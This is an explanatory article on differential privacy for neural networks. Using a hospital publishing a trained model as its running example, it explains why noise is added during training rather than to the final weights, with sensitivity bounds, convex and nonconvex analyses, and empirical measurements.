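# Why private neural networks add noise during training rather than to the final weights

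## What a private training method has to guarantee

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function fits a set of example records. Ideally the weights end up holding general patterns, such as the link between smoking and heart disease, an example Papernot and Thakurta give in *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy*. But the same weights may also record that Jane Smith has heart disease. Differentially private training is a family of methods for keeping the general patterns while hiding individual records such as Jane Smith's, by adding random noise somewhere between the records and the published result.

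Suppose a hospital wants to give other hospitals a network trained on the records of 10,000 patients, so it publishes the file. Anyone who downloads the file gets every weight. The hospital could add noise at every step of training, or train as usual and add noise once, to the finished weights. Most people who train private networks add it during training, as *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) advised, although adding it at the end looks much simpler because the training code stays the same. Whether the hospital should add noise during training depends on what it wants to promise its patients and how much noise each method needs to keep that promise.

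### What an attacker can try

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a patient's record tries to find out whether the hospital used it in training. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) points out that if the network concerns a single disease, learning that the record was used can reveal the patient's diagnosis. The attack works because a model's outputs tend to differ between records it was trained on and other records. In the best-known version, the Likelihood-Ratio Attack, the attacker trains many imitation models, some with the record and some without, measures each group's confidence in the record's correct label, and checks which group the published model resembles.

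Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, measured how including a real patient's data in training affects a model's predictions. They trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and then, for each patient, compared the models trained with that patient's history to those trained without it. In one set of electronic health records, a patient's inclusion significantly changed the predictions on 3.61% of the training records for a neural network and 93.53% for a random forest, a model made of many decision trees.

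In reconstruction, a more ambitious attack, the attacker tries to recover the record itself. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, gave an attacker the weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one. For logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input, the attacker can recover the missing record exactly by solving a system of equations. For neural networks, they trained a second network to produce the missing image from the weights, and it recovered faithful copies of training images from small image classifiers.

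The hospital's actual risk is less clear than this suggests. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, reran the Likelihood-Ratio Attack on models whose developers had taken ordinary precautions against overfitting (fitting the quirks of the training records), and found it much weaker. When at most a tenth of the candidate records were really in the training data, its positive results were also often unreliable. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) found no statistically significant membership signal in a large health-records model. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that an attacker with no prior knowledge of the data faces infinitely many candidate training sets, some arbitrarily far from the true one.

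Careful training can't replace noise, mainly because the hospital can't take the file back once it is released. A weak attack today is poor evidence about the attacks of ten years from now, and real attackers may be relatives, employers or insurers who already know plenty about a patient. Even carefully trained models that generalise well expose a small share of their records, according to *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*. The hospital therefore has good reason to want a proof that covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

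### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee of this kind. A training method has it if the method's output is nearly as likely whether or not any one record was in the data. In symbols, a randomised method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In the hospital's case, A is the whole training procedure and S is any set of possible weights. The inequality must hold in both directions because D and D′ can swap places.

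Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, but definitions of "differ" vary. Abadi and colleagues let one dataset contain a record that the other lacks. Others replace one record with another, which amounts to a removal plus an addition. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google researchers, estimates that the replacement version is roughly twice as strong at the same epsilon, so comparing two epsilons requires checking which definition each one uses.

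What counts as a record matters just as much. If one patient contributed twenty scans and the guarantee covers single scans, the patient gets far less protection than each scan does. In a worked example by Ponomareva and colleagues, a guarantee of epsilon 2 per example weakens to epsilon 40 for someone with twenty examples. The hospital should therefore treat everything it holds on one patient as a single record.

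Epsilon limits how much one record can change the odds of any output. With epsilon = 1, and ignoring delta for now, an outcome that has a 10% chance without Jane Smith's record has at most a 27% chance with it, since e is about 2.72. By Bayes' rule, the published weights can multiply an attacker's odds that Jane was in the data by at most 2.72. An attacker who started at 50% can reach at most 73%, and one who started at 1% can reach about 2.7%. At epsilon = 10, the attacker who started at 50% can reach 99.995%, which is hardly a limit at all. Yet Ponomareva and colleagues report that deep learning practitioners usually accept any epsilon up to 10.

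Delta is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Suppose that, for each record in the data, a method has probability δ of producing an output that could only occur if that record was there. With n records, an attacker can expect to identify δn people. For 10,000 patients, that is 0.01 people if δ = 10⁻⁶ and ten people if δ = 10⁻³. The usual advice is therefore to keep delta well below 1/n. The common noise methods don't fail this badly, but the definition alone would permit it.

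The guarantee does not stop the attacker from learning that smoking causes cancer and drawing conclusions about a smoker. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that this is not a violation, because the release should be compared with one made after the hospital had removed the smoker's record, and the attacker would learn the same thing about smoking from that release.

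### Why every dataset and every record

The inequality covers all pairs of neighbouring datasets, even ones that no hospital would ever hold. A guarantee only for typical patients would be much easier to provide, but they are not the patients most at risk. The records that models leak are often outliers, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) notes, and a patient with a rare disease may pull the weights in a direction that no other patient does. Papernot and Thakurta make the same point against the common misconception that a model which does well on new data must be private. Performance on new data is an average, so a good result doesn't guarantee privacy for each person.

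Differential privacy also allows for an attacker who knows every record but Jane's, and Abadi and colleagues allow for one who has planted some or all of the others. Training without randomness gives no protection against such an attacker. Balle and colleagues describe how an attacker with two candidates for the last record can train a model on each resulting dataset and see which one matches the published weights.

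The hospital also cannot decide to add only a little noise because it sees no unusual patients in its data. Noise that depends on the data reveals something about the data, as CAIDA, an internet research centre, explains in a discussion of the limits of differential privacy. If the hospital added more noise whenever it had an unusual patient, the amount of noise would reveal that patient's presence. Some researchers have tried assuming instead that the records come from a known distribution, but the patient's protection then depends on that assumption being true. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* warns against this approach.

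### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

How much noise hides one record? That depends on how much the record could have changed the result. The sensitivity of a calculation f is the largest change in its result over all neighbouring datasets:

sensitivity = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖

where the bars mean ordinary straight-line distance, so that the definition also works for long lists of numbers such as weights. A count of patients has sensitivity 1. A sum of numbers that can be arbitrarily large has infinite sensitivity, and no finite amount of noise will do.

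The Gaussian mechanism computes the result and adds an independent draw from a bell curve to each of its coordinates. For epsilon below 1, the classical formula for the standard deviation of that noise is

noise per coordinate = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The hospital might publish the average length of stay of its 10,000 patients. Stays can be very long, so it first counts any stay over 30 days as 30. Replacing one patient's record with another's then changes the average by at most 30/10,000 = 0.003 days. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula multiplies this sensitivity by about 10.6, which gives noise of about 0.03 days, or 46 minutes, too little to matter for planning beds. With only 100 patients, the sensitivity is 0.3 days and the noise is more than three days, which makes the published average almost useless.

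Weights are harder to protect than an average, partly because there are so many of them. The noise vector for a million weights is about a thousand times as long as the noise on one, so at the same privacy level the total disturbance is about 10,600 times the sensitivity. A network can tolerate a good deal of random disturbance, but the sensitivity still needs to be small.

The sensitivity in the formula must also be provable. If the true value is 0.003 but the best available proof gives 3, the hospital must add a thousand times more noise than it needs, and it still can't claim a stronger privacy guarantee. The last step of the analysis, calculating the noise, also affects accuracy. In the average-salary example in ICLR Blogposts' *Building Blocks of Differentially Private Training*, a closed formula gives noise of about 1,051, while a tighter numerical calculation gives about 806 for the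 same data and guarantee.

Two further properties make the guarantee usable in a long procedure like training. Composition is the rule for adding up the privacy lost over several private steps on the same data. The crudest version adds the epsilons and adds the deltas, so two releases at epsilon 0.5 have a combined epsilon of 1. Post-processing means that anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, is at least as private. Once the hospital has private weights, other hospitals can therefore run, compress or analyze the network without weakening the guarantee.

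### Where the noise can go

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The loss measures how badly the network's outputs match the records, on average. Its gradient has one entry per weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At each step the computer draws a random batch of records, averages their gradients and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η below, sets how far. An epoch is the number of steps needed to process as many records as the dataset holds. With 10,000 patients and batches of 100, an epoch is 100 steps, so training for fifty epochs takes 5,000 steps and uses Jane Smith's record about fifty times.

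*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) sketches this procedure and marks the loss function, the gradients and the final weights as places to add noise. Ponomareva and colleagues also consider adding it to the data and the predictions.

```
D ← patient records                  (1) noise in the data
J ← average loss over D              (2) noise in the loss function
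θ ← random starting weights
repeat for each step:
    B ← random batch from D
    g ← average gradient of J on B   (3) noise in the gradients
    θ ← θ − η × g
θ_final ← θ                          (4) noise in the final weights
answer ← prediction of θ_final       (5) noise in the predictions
```

A method can add noise at any one of these places, and post-processing then protects every later stage. Ponomareva and colleagues consider the data the hardest place, because noisy records must stay private under every possible use, including someone reading them one by one. Adding noise to the predictions usually reduces accuracy the least. But it protects patients only while the hospital keeps the weights on its own server and limits the number of questions, and this hospital wants to give the weights away. Adding noise to the loss function works well for some simple models, but the standard proofs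 require a convex loss, meaning one with no separate valleys, and a neural network's loss has many.

The remaining places to add noise are the gradients and the final weights. Adding noise to the gradients is called gradient perturbation. Its standard form, DP-SGD, shrinks any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so the sensitivity of each step is known in advance. Adding noise to the final weights is called output perturbation, and it requires a proven limit on how much one record can change the result of the entire training run.

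Abadi and colleagues argue that in general we may not have a "useful, tight characterization" of how the final weights depend on the training data, and that adding noise chosen for the worst case to those weights "would destroy the utility of the learned model". They therefore prefer to control the data's influence during training, in the gradient computation.

That passage relies on reasoning rather than experiments, and "in general" and "may not" leave room for exceptions. It is as much about what people can prove as about how networks behave. If someone could show that one patient's data changes the final weights only slightly, the hospital could put the size of that change into the Gaussian formula, add noise once and publish the weights.

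## How far one record can move the final weights

Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues explain in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) that the sensitivity for output perturbation is the largest distance between the final weights when ordinary training starts from the same weights on any two neighbouring datasets. The hospital can't find this distance by trying pairs of datasets, because there are endlessly many. The usual proof compares two training runs and bounds how much each step can add to the distance between their weights. The resulting bound is small for simple models with a convex loss but enormous for neural networks, partly because one record really can change where training ends.

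### Two runs with the same seed

Suppose one run trains on the hospital's 10,000 records, and a second trains on the same records except that another patient's record replaces Jane Smith's. Both runs use the same random seed, so they start from the same weights and process the records in the same order, with the replacement in Jane's position. For now, each step uses a single record.

The runs are identical until they reach Jane's place in the order, where their weights begin to differ slightly. After that, even the records they share can push the weights in different directions, because a gradient depends on the current weights as well as on the record.

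It is enough to compare runs that share a seed, even though an attacker won't know the seed. Wu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, justify this by noting that the random choices don't depend on anyone's data. Each seed is therefore as likely with Jane's record as without it, and the probability of any published result is an average over seeds. If the noise hides the gap for every seed, it also hides it on average.

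The limit has to hold for every seed, so Wu and colleagues shuffle the records and go through them all in each pass. If the computer drew a record independently at each step, then with the worst seed it would draw Jane's every time.

The tool for limiting the gap is a growth recursion from Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, who wanted to explain why trained models do well on new data. Like Wu and colleagues, they let neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record. Write d_t for the distance between the two runs after t steps, so that d_0 = 0. Let L be the greatest length that any record's gradient can have. Let ρ be a stretch factor, the most by which a step on a shared record can multiply the distance between two sets of weights. Then

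shared record: d_t ≤ ρ × d_{t−1}

differing record: d_t ≤ min(ρ, 1) × d_{t−1} + 2ηL

where η is the learning rate. For the second line, note that each run moves at most ηL in one step. At worst they move in opposite directions and the gap grows by 2ηL. If ρ is below 1 there is a better argument. Had both runs used Jane's record, the gap would have shrunk to at most ρ × d_{t−1}, and swapping in the substitute's gradient changes where the second run lands by at most 2ηL.

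Everything now depends on ρ, and ρ depends on the shape of the loss.

### Convex losses

A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. If the loss is also convex and the learning rate is at most 2/β, then ρ = 1, and steps on shared records never widen the gap.

The case of a single weight shows why. The slope of a convex loss never decreases from left to right, so it is at least as great at the right-hand run's weight as at the left-hand run's. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the slope, so it subtracts at least as much from the right-hand weight, and the gap narrows or stays the same. The cap on the learning rate prevents the runs from overshooting so far that they swap sides and end up further apart.

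For many weights, take two weight vectors v and w, and let g be the difference between their gradients. After one step,

(new gap)² = ‖v − w‖² − 2η⟨g, v − w⟩ + η²‖g‖²

where the angle brackets mean the inner product. For a convex, β-smooth loss this inner product is at least ‖g‖²/β. The new squared gap is therefore at most ‖v − w‖² − η(2/β − η)‖g‖², which is no larger than the old one as long as η ≤ 2/β.

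The gap can then grow only at steps that use the differing record. There are k of these in k passes, and each adds at most 2ηL, so

d_T ≤ 2kLη

where T is the total number of steps. If each step averages the gradients of b records, the differing record supplies only 1/b of the average, and the limit falls to 2kLη/b.

Suppose the hospital settles for logistic regression and scales each patient's measurements to a vector of length at most 1. Wu and colleagues then use L = β = 1. With a learning rate of 0.05, fifty passes and batches of 100, Jane's record can move the weights by at most 0.05. This limit holds for any set of patients, however rare their diseases. The number of patients doesn't appear in the formula, but Wu and colleagues point out that people often set the learning rate to about 1/√m for m records, so the limit usually shrinks as the dataset grows.

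The limit on how far one record can move the final weights increases with every pass, and the median shows that it has to. In the course slides *Trustworthy Machine Learning From an Optimization Lens*, Razaviyayn uses the median to ask whether private methods need strong convexity. In a hospital version, the model is a single weight w, and a patient who stayed x days contributes the loss |w − x|. Half the patients stayed 0 days and half stayed 30, so the average loss is flat between 0 and 30. If one patient's stay changes from 0 to 30, the average loss slopes down across that range to a minimum at 30.

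Two runs that start at 15 with a small learning rate take a long time to show this. In each pass, the differing record moves one run left by η and the other right by η, so after k passes they are exactly 2kη apart, which equals the limit because L = 1. The gap is still small when training stops, but it would grow with more passes.

Razaviyayn's slides restrict output perturbation to strongly convex problems or ones that behave similarly. That restriction makes sense if the hospital wants to publish the exact lowest point of the loss, which for the median can move by 15 days or more when one record changes. But Wu and colleagues' limit applies after a fixed number of training steps, so plain convexity is enough. *Differentially Private SGD with Non-Smooth Losses* (2021) extends the approach to convex losses that aren't smooth.

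### Strongly convex losses

A strongly convex loss curves upward by at least γ everywhere, so steps on shared records bring the two runs' weights closer together. For learning rates η up to 1/β, each such step multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 − ηγ.

Wu and colleagues use the learning rate 1/(γt) at step t, capped at 1/β in the early steps. The stretch factor at step t is then 1 − 1/t, or (t − 1)/t. If Jane's record comes up at step t, it adds at most 2L/(γt) to the gap. The remaining steps multiply this by

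t/(t+1) × (t+1)/(t+2) × … × (T−1)/T = t/T

and leave 2L/(γT). An early use of the record opens a wider gap than a late one, but more steps follow to close it, and the two effects cancel. (The capped steps leave no more than this either.) With m records and k passes, T = km, and the k uses of Jane's record together give

d_T ≤ k × 2L/(γkm) = 2L/(γm)

The limit no longer depends on the number of passes, so the hospital can train for as long as it likes. It is also inversely proportional to the number of patients.

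Logistic regression isn't strongly convex by itself, but the hospital can add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which makes γ = λ. The gradient of the penalty grows with the weights, so training must also keep the weights within some radius R, which gives L = 1 + λR. Wu and colleagues use R = 1/λ in their experiments, so L = 2. With 10,000 patients, one record can move the weights by at most 0.04 when λ = 0.01, and by at most 4 when λ = 0.0001. A stronger penalty lowers this limit but also holds the weights closer to zero, regardless of the data.

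Wu and colleagues add that using batches of b records divides all their limits by b. This is true of the convex limit but not the strongly convex one, if t now counts batches. Each use of Jane's record then adds 2L/(γtb), which is b times less than before, but the number of steps T also falls by a factor of b, to km/b. Multiplying by the factor t/T therefore gives 2L/(γkm), the same as without batches.

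The average length of stay can be used to check the formula. If each patient has the loss (w − x)²/2, where x is between 0 and 30 days, and the learning rate is 1/t, one pass computes the ordinary average, with or without batches. Replacing one of 10,000 patients can change that average by up to 0.003 days. With L = 30 and γ = 1, the formula gives a bound of 0.006. Dividing that bound by a batch size of 100 would give 0.00006, fifty times less than the real change, so the hospital would promise more privacy than it provides.

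Sensitivity can also be measured by ignoring the training run and comparing the lowest points of the two losses, as *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2021) does. Real training usually stops short of the lowest point, so *Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) adds the remaining distance twice, once for each run. This correction can be large. With γ = 0.01, a run whose loss is within 0.000001 of the minimum may still be 0.014 away in the weights, which adds 0.028 to a limit of 0.04. The growth recursion needs no such correction because it follows the steps that training takes.

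### Neural networks

The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the argument about slopes fails. If the loss is at least β-smooth, the triangle inequality still gives

new gap ≤ ‖v − w‖ + η‖g‖ ≤ (1 + ηβ) × ‖v − w‖

and the stretch factor is 1 + ηβ. Two runs near the top of a hill can actually part this fast. On the loss −βw²/2, for example, every step multiplies w by exactly 1 + ηβ.

With a learning rate of 0.05 and β = 1, the factor is 1.05. Over 1,000 steps it multiplies a gap by 1.05^1000, or about 10²¹. If L = 1 and Jane's record is in the first batch of 100, it opens a gap of at most 0.001, and the recursion allows that gap to reach about 10¹⁰³ by the end of the hospital's 5,000 training steps. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of real networks and found much slower growth, but the hospital needs a limit that holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

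Even this calculation assumes that the hospital knows L and β. Many networks use units whose slope jumps at zero, so no finite β exists. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the gradients of deep networks are often unbounded, or have bounds that are hard to compute. *Belt and Braces* (2024), a survey of private training across many devices, also warns that the sensitivity of the final weights may be unbounded.

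Clipping guarantees a finite limit without any β. If training shrinks every record's gradient to length C or less, each run moves at most ηC per step. Both runs start at the same point, so after T steps they are at most

2ηCT

apart. With C = 1, that is 500 for the hospital. This is a vast improvement on 10¹⁰³, but the proof never uses the fact that the two runs share 9,999 records. It would hold just as well if all the patients were different. Moreover, neither run can travel further than 250 from its start, so noise large enough to hide a gap of 500 would also bury whatever the network had learned. This is the sort of "overly conservative noise" that Abadi and colleagues had in mind.

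### A loss with two valleys

For some losses, one record does move the final weights a long way, so even a better proof than these could not show that the weights of every network barely move.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and every record but one has the loss (w² − 1)²/4. This loss has two equally deep minima, at w = −1 and w = +1, and a local maximum at w = 0. The remaining record has the same loss plus an extra term, which is −w in one dataset and +w in the neighbouring dataset. The −w term favours positive weights, and the +w term favours negative weights. Training starts at w = 0 and uses all m records at every step.

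At the hilltop, the slope of the shared loss is exactly zero, so the tilted record alone determines the direction of the first step. That step moves the weight by η/m, to the right in one run and to the left in the other. The loss on the other records has slope w³ − w, which then pushes the weight further from the hilltop. While w is small, each step multiplies it by about 1 + η, and the weight eventually settles near +1 or −1.

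With a learning rate of 0.05 and 10,000 patients, the first step is only 0.000005 long, but the weight passes 0.9 (or −0.9) after about 200 steps. With a million patients, it takes about 300 steps. In both cases, the final weights of the two runs differ by about 2. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because the tilted record's gradient is of ordinary size. The hospital wouldn't notice a difference in accuracy either, because both minima fit the shared records equally well.

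Hardt and colleagues similarly write that they are unable to prove "any reasonable form of stability" for training on all the records at once with a non-convex loss.

### Could a random start help?

The example only works if training starts exactly on the hilltop, but most networks start from random weights. Suppose the start is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The tilt moves the hilltop by about 1/m to one side or the other, so the two runs go in opposite directions only if the start falls in a strip 2/m wide, which has probability 1/m, or one in 10,000 for the hospital.

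If the gap is small for all but a fraction p of the seeds, the argument of Wu and colleagues still works once the hospital adds p, the failure rate, to delta. But a failure rate of one in 10,000 is a hundred times a delta of 10⁻⁶. More patients wouldn't solve the problem, since the failure rate is about 1/m and delta should stay well below 1/m.

Comparing runs with the same seed is a valid way to prove privacy, but it greatly overstates the danger in this example. The starting weight is secret as well as random, so the attacker doesn't know which valley to expect. The weight ends in the right-hand valley with probability 50.005% if the tilt is to the right and 49.995% if it is to the left. Seeing a weight near +1 therefore changes the attacker's odds by only 0.02%, and the hospital needs noise only for the tiny differences within each valley.

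This protection works only if the starting weights are random and stay secret. If the hospital fine-tunes a public network, as many people do, everyone knows the starting weights.

Even with a secret start, nobody knows how to prove a useful guarantee of this kind for a real network. The example has two possible endings and a formula for the boundary between them, but a network with a million weights has an enormous number of possible endings, and different starts generally lead to different ones. The hospital would have to show that training reaches each region of endings about equally often with and without Jane's record. It would have to show the same for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those where an attacker has planted records to put a boundary in an awkward place.

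Experiments can't replace the proof. To be 95% confident that the paired runs diverge for fewer than one seed in a million, the hospital would need about three million pairs of runs in which none diverged, and this would test only one pair of datasets.

### Attempts at a better limit

Most attempts to do better change the training or the model so that the gap can't grow as fast. For example, Hardt and colleagues consider learning rates that decay at least as fast as c/t, where c is a constant. The product of the stretch factors is then roughly T^(βc), a power of the number of steps instead of an exponential. They also use the fact that training often takes many steps to reach the differing record, and the gap is zero until then.

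Suppose β = c = L = 1, and a model trains on 10,000 patients for fifty passes, one record per step. If losses always lie between 0 and 1, their formula limits the expected difference in loss between the two trained models to about 0.2, whichever record differs. This bound helps predict average performance, but privacy needs more than an average over seeds. Half of the 0.2 is the 10% chance that the differing record comes up in the first 1,000 steps. In that case, their proof allows the greatest possible difference in loss, so a privacy proof would have to add the 10% to delta.

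The hospital can't use delta to cover those seeds too, because Jane's record has a one in 10,000 chance of coming first, which is more than a delta of 10⁻⁶ allows. If it comes first, the recursion gives a limit of about half a million on the final gap. Setting c = 0.1 reduces this limit to about 0.7, but the weights then can't move more than about 1.4 from their start during training, so the limit is still half the furthest they could move.

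Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, changes the stretch factor to 1 + η(β − μ), where μ is the strength of the decay. Once μ exceeds β, the runs come together. In the two-valley example, the hilltop curves downward at a rate of 1, so μ must exceed 1 to stop runs from separating there. The slope is then w³ + (μ − 1)w, which is zero only at w = 0, so weight decay strong enough to protect the record also removes both valleys and leaves the model nothing to learn.

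Designers can also build a network from Lipschitz-constrained layers, whose outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs. With bounded inputs and a suitable loss, this can give a proven L without clipping. But L only limits what the differing record adds. The loss is still nonconvex, so the stretch factor stays above 1.

Another option is to replace the network's loss. Jayaraman and Evans describe methods that use a convex polynomial instead, which may limit what the model can learn. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm whose privacy proof requires a bounded loss with a known L, but not convexity. It trains many models, each on a randomly perturbed loss, then averages them and adds noise to the average. Its inventors reported success on 15,000 records with 23 measurements each. Training so many models takes a lot of computation, and the algorithm's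 accuracy proof still requires convexity.

Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, start from the one dataset that the model's owner has. For each weight, they keep an interval that contains every value training could reach if someone added or removed up to k records. At each step, they bound the gradients possible anywhere within the current intervals, allow for the worst k additions and removals, and widen the intervals to match. The method needs a fixed starting point and clips each entry of each gradient, but it doesn't need a convex loss. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, tighten the intervals with more elaborate optimisation.

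Intervals can't make an unstable run stable. In the two-valley example, a correct interval must contain both −1 and +1. The hospital also can't use the intervals directly to set the noise, because they depend on its own patients' data. Wicker and colleagues deal with this through smooth sensitivity, which takes account of datasets one, two, three and more changes away, giving less weight to more distant ones, so it changes only slowly from one dataset to the next. Computing it exactly is intractable for general models, so they compute an upper limit. They use that limit to add noise to single predictions, not to publish weights, and it reduces the noise in those predictions by up to a factor of ten.

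Certified unlearning looks closer to what the hospital needs. If Jane withdraws her consent, the hospital could alter the trained weights and add noise so that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a network trained without her record. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that any differentially private training method satisfies this definition. An unlearning certificate doesn't imply differential privacy, because it covers only the removal of particular records from a particular dataset. Some methods estimate the effect of a removal from the slope and curvature of the loss, and Sosnin and colleagues caution that their certificates can be inaccurate when the loss isn't convex.

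*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) measures each person's effect along the training run, so an ordinary patient needs less noise than an unusual one. When training has no random noise, the method gives an explicit certificate for any smooth convex loss. For noisy training, its limits on each person's effect hold with high probability for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. These limits depend on the data, so the hospital couldn't use them directly to set the noise on a published network.

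## Measuring the effect of one record instead of proving a limit

A proved limit has to cover every possible dataset, including ones designed to disrupt training. A real patient's record may change the final weights much less than that limit allows. The hospital could train its network many times, swap one patient's record between runs, measure how much the final weights change, and add just enough noise to hide the largest change it finds.

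Hyland and Tople (2019) took such measurements in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, considering the same situation of a hospital that trains on its own patients' data and shares only the final weights. The movements were small for logistic regression but too large to hide even for neural networks with fewer than a thousand weights.

### What the measurements found

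Hyland and Tople used four datasets, each with two classes: photographs of planes and birds (CIFAR2), handwritten threes and fives (MNIST-binary), census records of high and low earners (Adult), and map data for two types of forest (Forest). On each dataset, they trained logistic regression models with 50 to 101 weights and neural networks with one hidden layer and 511 to 817 weights. They did about 138,000 training runs in all.

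Researchers estimated sensitivity by comparing the final weights of training runs that used the same seed and the same dataset, except for one replaced record. The table gives the largest distance they found, next to the proved limit for convex losses.

| Dataset | Training records | Logistic regression, measured | Logistic regression, proved | Neural network, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR2 | 9,000 | 0.057 | 0.314 | 4.813 |
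| MNIST-binary | 10,397 | 0.059 | 0.252 | 7.688 |
| Adult | 29,305 | 0.036 | 0.164 | 3.891 |
| Forest | 378,783 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 3.307 |

For logistic regression, the proved limit is three to six times the largest measured movement of the weights. Hyland and Tople conclude that the limit is loose. But the limit has to hold for all datasets, and for some convex losses, such as the one for the median, one record can move the weights that far. At least part of the gap may exist because these four datasets are milder than the worst case.

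The neural networks moved 84 to 165 times as far as the logistic regression models. They have about ten times as many weights, but that would make the distance only about three times as long if every weight moved equally far. More data didn't reduce the movement much either. Forest has 42 times as many records as CIFAR2, yet its largest movement is only about a third smaller.

A few runs produced the largest movements. Hyland and Tople suspect that the differing record came up near the start of training in those runs, so the gap had the most time to widen under the growth recursion. They saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network (a type designed for images) with 1,448 weights.

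### The noise this would require

Suppose the hospital treated these measurements as the true sensitivity and wanted epsilon = 1, the edge of the range where the classical Gaussian formula applies. Hyland and Tople set delta to one over the square of the number of records, which is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ for CIFAR2. The formula then multiplies the sensitivity by about 6.07:

neural network: 4.813 × 6.07 ≈ 29 per weight

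logistic regression: 0.057 × 6.07 ≈ 0.35 per weight

When Hyland and Tople trained the CIFAR2 network with different seeds, its weights varied with a standard deviation of about 0.44. The noise would be 66 times as large. They left neural networks out of their accuracy tests because noise on this scale tends to make such models useless.

Noise harms logistic regression much less. On CIFAR2, noise based on the measured movement lowers accuracy from 78.8% to 76.3%, while noise based on the proved limit lowers it to 71.9%. On Adult, accuracy falls from 83.4% to 81.0% with the measured movement and to 53% with the proved limit. If measurement were a safe substitute for proof, it would be very useful to a hospital with a simple model, but it still wouldn't make the neural network usable.

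### Can the seed hide the record?

Changing the random seed almost always moved the weights further than changing a record did. An attacker who doesn't know the seed might therefore be unable to tell whether the weights reflect Jane Smith's record or just the seed. Hyland and Tople tried to count this randomness towards the hospital's privacy.

They treat the final weights as a fixed point plus bell-curve noise from the seed, as if ordinary training were already a Gaussian mechanism. Dividing the noise needed for epsilon = 1 by the noise the seed supplies then gives a rough epsilon for training with no added noise. On CIFAR2 this is 4.2 for logistic regression and 66 for the neural network. (The classical formula doesn't hold for values above 1, so they are better read as ratios than as guarantees.)

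The network does so badly, even though the seed moves its weights further than a record does, because the seed's effect is spread over 521 weights. Two runs with different seeds typically end about 14 apart, but the standard deviation along any one direction is only about 0.44. A record that moves the weights by 4.8 in a single direction moves them 11 standard deviations, and an attacker who knows which direction to check will notice.

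Hyland and Tople also tried adding only the noise that the seed doesn't already supply. Since the variances of independent bell curves add, the extra noise is

√(target² − seed²)

where both terms are standard deviations. For logistic regression on CIFAR2, this lowers the added noise from 0.346 to 0.336. Across the four datasets, the gain in accuracy was at most 0.67 percentage points, even using the measured movements. For the neural network, the required noise stays at 29.

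Even these small savings depend on the seed's randomness following a bell curve. Hyland and Tople tested each weight separately and found that most were consistent with a bell curve. But two weights can each follow a bell curve while always rising and falling in proportion. Some combination of them then doesn't vary with the seed, so the seed's randomness can't mask a record's effect on that combination. Hyland and Tople say their results are not a privacy guarantee.

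### Why the largest measured movement is not a sensitivity

Suppose the hospital published its average length of stay without capping long stays at 30 days. If none of its 10,000 patients stayed longer than 20 days, replacing one patient's record with another's would never change the average by more than 0.002 days. A patient who stayed 300 days could change it by 0.03 days, fifteen times as much. The hospital's measurement would miss this larger effect because it never tested such a patient, but differential privacy has to protect that patient too.

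With a neural network, the hospital can't even be sure of finding the largest effect that any one of its own patients' records has on the weights, because that effect also depends on the random seed and on everyone else's records.

The measured maximum also depends on private data, so the amount of noise could reveal that Jane's record was used. With 521 weights, an attacker who knows all the other records and the seed can estimate that amount to within about 3% by computing the weights without noise and subtracting them from the released weights.

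Hyland and Tople avoid this problem by assuming the hospital can take its measurements on a similar public dataset. The amount of noise then reveals nothing about the patients, but the hospital is relying on other people's records to estimate how far one of its own patients' records can move the weights.

Rubinstein and Aldà (2017), in *Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling*, proved a privacy guarantee for noise set by sampling. Their method draws random pairs of neighbouring datasets, which differ in one replaced record, and measures how much the result changes for each pair. It then sets the noise using one of the largest changes. The guarantee, called random differential privacy, exempts a fraction γ of the pairs that the sampling distribution would produce. For γ = 5%, their theorem requires about 1,300 pairs of runs.

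Measuring sensitivity can greatly reduce the noise required. For a support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, the sampled sensitivity was about 0.01, while the proved limit was over 20. But the training data consisted of two tidy artificial clusters, and the proof also covers points placed anywhere in the allowed range. The 5% of pairs that are exempt are, by design, those in which one record matters most, so the people who lose protection are likely to be the unusual patients who need it.

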